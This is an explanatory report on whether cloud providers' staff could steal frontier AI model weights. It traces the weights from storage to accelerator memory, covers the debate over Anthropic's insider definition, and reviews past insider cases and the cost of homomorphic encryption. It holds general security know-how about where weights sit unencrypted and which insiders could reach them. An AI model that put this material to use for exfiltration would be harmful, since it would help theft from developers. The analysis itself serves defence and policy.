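# Cloud compute providers as an insider threat to frontier model weights

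## How a frontier model is served on rented machines

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, run them largely on computers rented from a few cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several of these cloud companies also sell AI models of their own. A model is a very large file of numbers, and a computer has to read those numbers to answer a question, so whoever owns or operates the computer is well placed to copy them. Security specialists use the word insider for a person whose position gives access that outsiders lack. A cloud company and its staff may be insiders in this sense, and if they are, the practical question is what a developer can do about it.

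### What a thief would get

A model's weights are numbers that the developer sets by training, a long process of small adjustments using an enormous body of data. The model's architecture fixes the order and layout of its arithmetic. Together, the weights and architecture are enough to run the model. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to stop someone stealing a model's weights. It focused on the weights rather than the training data or source code because everything costly about a model ends up in the weights. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief doesn't pay to train the model, but still needs its architecture and machines for inference. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights,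 and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

Someone who steals a model's weights first gains use of the model without its owner's safeguards. A developer that serves its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A thief can run the model on his own machines, where nobody is watching, and retrain it until it stops refusing. The owner cannot recall the stolen file. RAND counts at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, as having leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about a model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

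A rival laboratory would want the file for the research that went into it. It could study the architecture, examine the model's internals and use the model to generate as much training data as it wanted. It is less clear how much of the developer's training method a rival could recover, because the weights contain the result of training but not the steps that produced it.

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make it up), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte. That is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models while they run, gives for the largest models, which is hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. No current accelerator can hold a terabyte,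 so the owner splits the model across, say, eight of them with 125 gigabytes on each, or sixteen older ones with half as much on each.

Such a group holds one complete copy of the model and can serve a limited number of people at once, so the owner sets up more groups at many sites. One data centre that Anthropic rents has over 220,000 GPUs. If a tenth of them ran the example model in groups of sixteen, that site would hold about 1,375 complete copies.

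RAND says the large size of these files makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This holds for a thief who has to send a terabyte out over a monitored network, but much less for someone with physical access to the machine, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive.

### Owner, provider and user

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to any inference: the model owner, which developed the model; the user, who sends a question and wants an answer; and the compute provider, which owns or operates the machines. The owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, and the user wants to keep the questions and answers secret from the owner and the provider. The provider wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see the weights or the conversations. Protecting the weights and protecting the conversations require separate designs, and a system that protects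 the conversations may not protect the weights.

Providers sell both infrastructure and finished model services. The infrastructure includes virtual machines, accelerators, private networks, storage and key management services. The model owner installs its own inference software and decides what runs there, while the provider controls the hardware and the software beneath the virtual machine. With a finished service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, the provider's own customers send queries to a model and pay the provider for the responses. When the provider also operates the software that serves the model, more of its systems and probably more of its staff could reach the weights.

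A cloud company that lists a model in its catalogue does not necessarily run that model. The company can handle sales and billing while the developer controls the machines that produce the answers.

### From storage to the accelerator

Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is moving between machines, and data in use is being processed. The first two are routinely encrypted, but the weights of a working model are in use most of the time.

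The terabyte file starts out in the provider's storage service, and the large clouds encrypt stored files by default. How much this protects the owner from the provider depends on who controls the decryption key. A key management system (KMS) stores decryption keys and controls who may use them. If the provider runs both the KMS and the storage, it holds both the encrypted file and the key to it. The file is then sent over the data centre's network to a server, normally encrypted again.

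Encryption usually stops protecting the weights at the server. The host processor, the ordinary CPU that runs the operating system and feeds the accelerators, obtains the key and decrypts the file into its own memory. On a standard machine, the weights are then readable there. Some processors can encrypt their memory and prevent even the operating system from reading it, but this is part of confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that the owner has to choose and build around.

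Next the host sends each accelerator its 125 gigabytes of weights over a link inside the server. With ordinary settings, this link also carries them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify this transfer as the main difficulty in extending protection from the CPU to the accelerator. They describe a fix in which the CPU re-encrypts the weights before sending them and the accelerator decrypts them on arrival.

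The weights end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers package together with the accelerator's processor. They stay there for as long as the model is in service, which may be weeks, because the chip must reread them for each new piece of text it produces. Even in the better designs, the weights are unencrypted in this memory. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe builds protection into the accelerator and limits unencrypted data to the accelerator's private memory.

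Another set of wires connects the accelerators to each other, since no single accelerator holds the whole model. These wires mostly carry intermediate results, though an operator can also load weights across them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these connections out of their analysis and treat the accelerator as a single device, a simplification that doesn't hold for a terabyte model split across eight chips.

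A lot of other software surrounds this path. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists scheduling platforms, logging services, model-loading frameworks and the systems that control who can log in, and says each has its own vulnerabilities. The provider runs much of this software.

### Who hosts OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI names Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services (AWS), CoreWeave and Google Cloud as cloud partners. Most of its inference runs on Nvidia chips. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* (April 2026), Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. It also has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may now serve its products from any cloud.

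In an earlier version of its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI listed model architecture, weights and inference code among the property to which Microsoft kept its rights. The same agreement left Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own or with others. Microsoft is therefore a potential rival to the company whose models it hosts, but its licence gives it little reason to steal the weights. A Microsoft employee who wanted to sell the weights, or a foreign agent on the payroll, has no such licence, so the agreement does not change the risk from either.

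OpenAI runs workloads on clusters of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips built by Amazon. AWS also began selling OpenAI's models to its own customers in 2026, one day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell them, The Next Web reported. OpenAI has also arranged to use the cloud of Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with ChatGPT. The arrangement covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's API in countries including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025) reports that the two companies settled the deal in May 2025 after months of talks.

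Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, gives a longer list of agreements: Amazon (up to 5 gigawatts), Google and Broadcom (another 5, starting in 2027), Microsoft and Nvidia ($30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud) and the data-centre company Fluidstack. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

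In the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (quoted from Bloomberg in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude, and build or sell competing models. Resale through the three clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

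Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest backers. Bloomberg calculates Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that the stake cannot exceed 12% and carries no votes or board seat. The shares therefore give Amazon no formal say in how Anthropic guards its weights. Owning shares gives a host some reason to protect the value of what it hosts, but a competitor's research is still attractive to it, and the shares matter little to an individual technician.

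Leaving a provider is expensive. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036 whether or not it uses the machines, and Mint reports that Anthropic can cancel only in cases involving a material breach by Amazon. A developer with such a contract can move its weights elsewhere if it comes to distrust its host, but distrust alone does not end its obligation to pay.

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from the parent company of a rival laboratory. SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Three months later, Anthropic rented all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, which has over 220,000 GPUs, while xAI continued to use a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said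 the new capacity would go directly to Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, so it is reasonable to infer that Claude's weights are in the memory of machines that SpaceX owns.

By October the agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to the prospectus as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said publicly that the company reserves the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Musk's remark is about cutting off a tenant, not copying its files, but it shows that SpaceX controls the building.

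Providers at the other end of the market have hardly any history. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a newly launched cloud company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). A contract for capacity does not show that a leading model's weights are on the machines. Even so, the Atlantic Council warns that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the large ones, and that developers may be tempted to put access ahead of security because computing power is scarce.

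Anthropic plans to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under what it calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners would supply the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity inside, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Its competitors would no longer have access to the server rooms in these data centres, but the people who did would still work for another company.

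### The five security levels

How much any of this matters depends on which attackers the owner means to stop. RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale that companies and policymakers have since adopted as a common vocabulary. Each level names the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals who make a moderate effort or pick targets of opportunity.
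- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-level hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND addressed its recommendations to AI developers about their own security. People disagree about whether the insiders that SL3 is meant to defend against include a technician who works for a cloud company.

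## Who counts as an insider at a compute provider

A cloud company's employees have very different degrees of access to a customer's machines, and a measure that stops one of them may not stop another. Five cases need separate treatment: a technician who acts alone, an administrator with privileged access to software, a group of employees who work together, an operation ordered by the company's executives, and a provider that a state has infiltrated or compelled.

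### Five kinds of provider insider

A lone technician has a badge that opens the server hall and a legitimate reason to handle the machines, such as replacing failed parts, but usually has no login on the servers. A drive from the storage system holds only an encrypted file, so a technician who wants the weights has to get them from a running machine, using tools that fit in a bag, before someone notices in person or on camera. The likely motives are money, a grudge or blackmail. Few technicians have the accelerators to run a frontier model, so one who steals the weights also needs a buyer.

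Administrators, who may never visit the data center, maintain the software beneath the customer's virtual machine, the key management service (KMS), the scheduler or the firmware, and one command can reach thousands of servers. Someone who can make the KMS release a key can decrypt the stored file without physical access to an accelerator. However, software access leaves records, and a provider can design its systems to remove much of that access. AWS built its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no way to log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim when it reviewed the design. This design restrains the people who operate the system more than the engineers who write and update it.

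Many controls rely on employees to watch each other. A rule that two people must approve any access to a key fails if both are part of the theft, and an access log doesn't help if the person who reviews it is involved too. A colluding group can therefore do things that none of its members could do alone. But each additional person approached might report the plan. If each has a one in five chance of doing so, a thief who needs three colleagues has about a 49% chance of being exposed while recruiting them.

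Executives can change the controls instead of evading them. They can send the guards elsewhere, assign a customer's workload to a machine that their engineers have prepared, or have someone edit the access records afterwards. They can also use the company's hardware laboratories. Unlike a technician, a provider that develops its own AI could immediately use the stolen weights, because it already has the accelerators to run the model and the researchers to study it.

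A state can get access to the weights through one employee or through the company itself. An intelligence service that recruits a technician gains the technician's access and adds training, equipment and patience. A government can also compel the provider by law, even if its executives are unwilling, and may forbid them to tell the customer. Each government has power over the machines on its territory, so their location matters. A state may want the model for its army or its spies, so the theft doesn't have to make commercial sense.

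The model owner's employees are a separate problem. Some have permission to handle the weights, which makes them more dangerous than most of the people above, but the owner hires them, sets their access rules and reads the logs of what they do. With the provider's employees, the owner depends on the provider's hiring and logs, and may be unable to check either.

An outsider who breaks into the provider gets the access of whichever account he takes over, including an administrator's. Unlike the technician, though, he works remotely and has to send the file out over a network, where an egress limit (a cap on outgoing data) can slow him down.

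### The wording of Anthropic's policy

The meaning of "insider" matters when a developer promises to protect its weights against some people and not others. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment about the safeguards its models must have. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, includes a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that might significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction, or that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

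For these models, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counted among these attackers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees", and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, including by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

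A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrows the promise further by dividing insiders according to whether they have "access to systems that process model weights". An insider without such access is a "basic" risk, which Anthropic undertook to guard against. An insider who has permanent access, or can request temporary access, is a "sophisticated" risk and out of scope. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the label depends only on access, whatever the insider's skill, so it includes a careless new employee with the right permissions.

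This wording was new. The previous version of the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", and eight days later it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the public version into dropping its safeguards than by stealing the weights. It did not think the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model changed the risk much.

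A weak point in this reasoning is that criminal hackers, whom Anthropic did promise to stop, often take over employees' accounts. A defence that would fail against an employee with access may also fail against a criminal who has stolen that employee's credentials.

None of these definitions mentions cloud company staff. Elsewhere in the same standard, Anthropic committed to documenting how its models would meet the criteria even when they run in a partner's environment, so the commitment still applies when Amazon hosts a model. It is unclear whether an Amazon employee who tries to steal the model would count as an insider, a corporate spy or neither.

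### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its security commitments (Habryka 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*). He pointed out that the commitments covered "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Anthropic's models. Habryka considered these teams the most likely to try to steal Claude's weights, since a rival AI developer has far more use for them than a carmaker does.

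Habryka's next premise is that weights under ASL-3 protection sit in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He inferred this from the number of cloud regions in which customers could use Claude. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, which it keeps under ASL-3 protection, as available through all three companies' clouds. The inference is strong for Amazon and Google but weaker for Microsoft, which had announced its partnership with Anthropic on the day Habryka published, because a cloud company can sell a model that runs on another company's machines.

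From there he argued that a senior executive at any of the three could give an espionage team practically unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights on it. The team might alter the access records, or redirect a new copy of the model to a server it chose. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or access logs that the provider couldn't falsify. Even if it did, he wrote, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines. His premise is plausible, because the owner of a building normally controls who goes into it, but he hadn't seen the contracts or the buildings and had no direct evidence of what Anthropic had negotiated.

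Habryka then claimed that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights "without too much difficulty". His evidence was partly the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential inference, which describes protections that would make extraction much harder. He took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's hosts had not yet adopted them all. A recommendation to adopt protections is some evidence that they are missing, but it doesn't show how difficult extraction would be, which depends on the hardware.

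Finally, Habryka argued that none of Anthropic's exclusions covered the team. He took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors, so employees of Amazon or Google were outsiders. He thought the exclusion for about ten exceptionally capable groups didn't apply either, because someone with physical access to the server doesn't need a novel chain of software attacks. He added that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, many other organisations would too, bringing the total well above ten.

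If all of this is right, Anthropic had promised protection that it could not deliver. Habryka's complaint was that the company had published a specific promise and appeared not to be keeping it. He did not call the underlying decision reckless, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's weaker data-centre security had made matters worse by exposing the weights to a wider range of attackers, but he was "really not confident" of this.

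### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the three providers could extract the weights even if a senior executive wanted them to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 revision dealt with the concern, and added some remarks off the record.

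These two answers are compatible but reassuring in different ways. The first is that the protections apply in the cloud, and the second is that they don't have to stop this particular attacker.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the second point more fully. He wrote that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because the May revision excluded sophisticated insiders. He considered it natural to count a provider's employees as insiders, and linked to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that includes vendors and repair staff among the people an organisation has trusted with access. He also argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that their employers have their own reasons to vet them and limit their numbers.

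Habryka replied that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that none outside Anthropic shared this reading. He thought it absurd that, under this reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to its competitors' chief executives and remain within its policy, because the recipients would then be insiders. Another commenter searched RAND's report on weight security for the word "insider". The report gives "company employees" as an example of insiders, so the term could include other people, but it mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses the threat.

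Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, though he and the readers he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition.

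Karnofsky and Habryka were counting different people. Karnofsky meant people with *authorised access to the weights*, meaning permission to handle them. Habryka followed the footnote, which refers to access to the *systems* that process the weights. A technician who replaces accelerators has access to such a system but no permission to read what is on it. Habryka pointed out that permission is irrelevant to who could steal the weights.

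Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access all along, and that even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. This changed his position considerably, because if only people with authorised access are sophisticated insiders, a partner's employee who can touch the machine but has no permission to read the weights is back in scope. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, but he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

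Habryka remained unconvinced. By then he estimated that hundreds of people had both opportunity and motive, or perhaps only tens if few executives had authorised access. Neither man had a count from the providers.

The table applies the three readings to the five kinds of provider insider.

| Attacker at the provider | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | Insiders include anyone with access to the systems | Only authorised access to the weights excludes someone (Karnofsky's later position) |
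|---|---|---|---|
| Lone technician | Named in neither list | Out of scope | In scope |
| Administrator | Named in neither list | Out of scope | In scope, unless authorised to handle the weights |
| Colluding group | In scope if it counts as a criminal group | Out of scope | In scope, unless a member is authorised |
| Operation ordered by executives | In scope, as corporate espionage | Out of scope | Unclear; Karnofsky first called it out of scope |
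| State-recruited or compelled provider | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Habryka has the better case on the meaning of the text. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the change by the small number of "employees" who might steal a model. It is hard to read either as referring to thousands of people employed by other companies. Anthropic does have a formal answer, because the policy lets its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, settle any unintended ambiguity.

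Whether Anthropic broke its promise is much less certain, because that depends on how well the providers' buildings and machines are secured against the providers' own executives, and neither side published evidence about this. Karnofsky's concession also made the promise more demanding, since Anthropic now had to be well protected against people with physical access to the servers.

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for large compute providers, choose another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". The policy commits Anthropic to try to clear up ambiguities in its next update, and Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification. But in the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by access to systems and kept corporate espionage in scope. The August 2026 report also leaves sophisticated insiders out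 of scope, according to a security commentator's reading of it (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### Would a provider want to do it?

Karnofsky doubted that any of these companies had a team whose job was to steal from partners with executive approval, or that executives would agree to such theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was in November 2025. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't derive either number from data. The chance of a successful theft would be lower than 6%, since some attempts would fail.

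The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka on Twitter that if Microsoft were caught stealing weights, the damage to its market value would far exceed any possible gain. Habryka answered with an example in which 30% of a company's value depends on whether it has the best AI model, and stealing a rival's weights would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 30% × 10%, or 3% of the company's value. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 30% of the company's value to outweigh the expected gain. For a company worth $3 trillion, the expected gain would be $90 billion and the necessary penalty more than $900 billion.

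The calculation assumes that the company keeps the benefit even when it is caught. If it loses the benefit in that case, the expected gain falls only to 2.7% and the necessary penalty to 27%. The necessary penalty depends much more on the chance of being caught. If that chance is 50%, a penalty of 6% of the company's value is enough to deter the theft. If it is 1%, the penalty would have to be three times the company's value, which no court or market can impose. A model owner can do little about the size of the penalty, but it may be able to make detection more likely.

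Habryka's other figures overstate what a thief would gain. Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their money from businesses that would survive having the second-best model. The stolen weights would also be only one model, and competitors replace their leading models within months. If the theft raises the chance of having the best model by 2 percentage points instead of 10, the gain is 0.6% of the company's value, and a penalty of 6% offsets it even when the chance of detection is only 10%. Habryka said that the theft didn't look like a great bet at the time, but that it could become one within a few months as more of these companies' value came to depend on AI.

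He compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value in the two trading days after the story broke in September 2015. A penalty of the size in Habryka's example is therefore possible, but the prospect of one did not deter Volkswagen from cheating.

A calculation about the company's value also leaves out the people who would carry out the theft. In the United States, an individual who steals a trade secret can face up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. An executive who owns one ten-thousandth of the $3 trillion company would gain about $9 million from the $90 billion but would face the full prison sentence. Hodak thought this put the matter beyond any business calculation. Habryka replied that executives do sometimes commit felonies under enough pressure,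 as they did at Volkswagen. The threat of prison probably still makes the operation harder to staff, because the executives would need engineers, who would each face the same threat for a smaller reward.

A cloud company also depends on the trust of customers outside AI. Banks, hospitals and governments store their records on its machines, and if it stole a model's weights, they would have to ask whether it had read their records too. It could also lose the AI developer as a customer. Anthropic's long contract with Amazon lets Anthropic cancel over a material breach, and stealing Anthropic's main asset would presumably be one.

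These deterrents protect the owner mainly against executives. A technician with a large debt loses nothing when the employer's shares fall, and may think only of the buyer's offer. A foreign intelligence officer can be safely home before anyone notices the theft. Both are likely to have more incentive to steal as models improve. According to ai.rud.is's summary of its August 2026 report, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly. It also expects the attack surface to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with less mature security.

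### Past cases

The best-known cases of misconduct or lax supervision at cloud companies are useful mainly as evidence of how providers control their staff, because they don't involve a customer's model weights.

In 2010 Google dismissed David Barksdale, an engineer whose job gave him broad access to its systems, after he used that access to look into teenagers' accounts. Gawker, which broke the story, reported that he had read call logs and contact lists. The case shows an administrator abusing legitimate access for personal reasons. It is weaker evidence on whether an administrator could copy a terabyte unnoticed, because a few people's call logs are tiny by comparison and Google has had many years since then to tighten its controls.

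In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, another Google engineer, copied more than a thousand of Google's own files about the chips and software in its AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google first detected the uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after they began. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. His case is good evidence that someone inside a major provider will steal AI secrets for a rival or a foreign state. However, his job allowed him to open those files, and a customer's weights should be harder for such an employee to reach.

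Paige Thompson was an outsider when she took the personal data of some 100 million customers of the bank Capital One in 2019, although she is sometimes described as a cloud insider. She had left Amazon about three years earlier, and she got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured on its rented servers. She may have known better than most people where to look, but she had no special access.

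ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many of the escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. A competent attacker could probably have defeated this control, even though the Defense Department has more power to demand security than any AI company has. Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the state could have made use of the engineers' access. ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had stolen anything, and Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The reporting doesn't establish that Microsoft used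 the same arrangement for machines that hold model weights.

Other suppliers' staff have also gained unauthorized access to AI developers' models. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They could send the model questions but never reached its weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

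Anthropic had also left the vetting of such contractors to the suppliers. Roughly 50,000 people had access through its feedback platforms, and it later acknowledged that many of the suppliers had screened people inadequately, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The large cloud providers may well screen their employees more carefully than these suppliers screened data labellers. But when a supplier does the vetting, the model's owner can go months without learning that it is inadequate.

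## Why the weights must be decrypted to run the model

The honesty of a provider's staff matters because its machines hold readable weights while the model runs. If the machines could run the model on encrypted weights, a technician or executive who copied their memory would get nothing useful. Cryptographers have known for years how to do this in principle, but for a large language model it still adds an enormous amount of computation.

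### What the chip does with a weight

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. For example, a tiny layer might have four weights, 2 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 3 in the second. If its inputs are 4 and 5, the first output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13, and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15.

Suppose the owner encrypts a weight of 2 with the kind of cipher that protects stored files, and it becomes 9,174. The chip can multiply 9,174 by an input of 4, but the result, 36,696, has no useful relation to the correct answer, 8, and decrypting it gives nonsense. Ordinary ciphers are designed to destroy arithmetic patterns, because any that survived could help someone break the cipher. The chip therefore needs the unencrypted weight. It could decrypt each weight just before use and erase it afterwards, but then the machine would need the key, and whoever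 controls the machine might take the key instead.

A machine can run a model without readable weights only if the weights are encoded so that adding and multiplying the encoded numbers gives an encoded version of the right answer. Fully homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation both provide such an encoding.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result that only the keyholder can read. In a toy version, the weights are 2 and 1, and the inputs are 4 and 5. The owner picks a secret key, 1,001, and encrypts each weight by adding a random multiple of it. The 2 becomes 2 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,059, and the 1 becomes 1 + 23 × 1,001 = 23,024. The provider sees the weights only in this encrypted form and computes 57,059 × 4 + 23,024 × 5 = 343,356. The owner divides this by 1,001 and keeps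 the remainder, 13, which equals 2 × 4 + 1 × 5.

The toy scheme is easy to break, because anyone who correctly guesses two weights can subtract them from the encrypted versions and look for a common factor. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encrypted number. The error grows with every operation, and after a certain number of multiplications in a row it would be too large to recover the answer. Before that happens, the computer has to run a repair step called bootstrapping, which in effect decrypts and re-encrypts the number without revealing it. Bootstrapping is slow, so *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for choosing where in the model to do it. Better placement alone roughly halved bootstrapping time for Llama-3-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model.

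Encrypted numbers are also large. Most recent work on encrypted language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed bootstrapping with settings under which a full-size block holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 25 megabytes. That is roughly 750 bytes per number, compared with the one or two bytes it might need unencrypted. Bootstrapping a single block took about 19 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

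The parts of a model that aren't simple sums and products also add computation. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into proportions, and CKKS can do neither directly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces such functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. The wider the range of values a polynomial has to cover, the more terms it needs. Language models tend to produce a few values far larger than the rest, which widens the range and makes the calculation longer for every value.

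*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest time per output token among these systems. The table lists times for reading a prompt and writing an answer separately, because a model can process the prompt's tokens together but has to produce its answer one token at a time.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | Write one token | 33 seconds |
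| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Write one token | Under 100 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | Read 128 tokens | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Read 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds |

At 33 seconds per token, a 500-word answer takes about six hours. Without encryption, speed is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can read the weights from its memory. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 reads about a terabyte per second, so a single GPU needs about 0.014 seconds per token. The encrypted version is therefore about 2,400 times slower, and because it runs on eight GPUs instead of one, it uses about 19,000 times as much GPU time. The gap is probably larger in practice, because an ordinary server can answer many users in the same pass through the weights.

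### Encrypting the weights instead of the prompt

None of the systems in the table would stop Amazon from copying Claude. In each, the user encrypts the prompt and the server processes it with unencrypted weights. Fan and colleagues state that their system does not protect the server's weights. Yu and colleagues want to keep the weights secret only from the user. They assume that the model's owner also runs the machines, which is not true of a developer that rents them.

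FHE can also be used to encrypt the weights instead of the queries, as in the toy example. The owner gives the provider only encrypted weights, keeps the key, and decrypts each answer. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights and encrypted queries as the two common arrangements.

Encrypting the weights is likely to take more computation than encrypting only the prompt, because it requires more multiplications in which both numbers are encrypted. In the toy example, the provider multiplied encrypted weights by the readable inputs 4 and 5, and the result was encrypted. In a real model, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so from the second layer on, the provider would be multiplying encrypted weights by encrypted inputs. When only the prompt is encrypted, the weights stay readable, so most of the large multiplications involve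 just one encrypted number.

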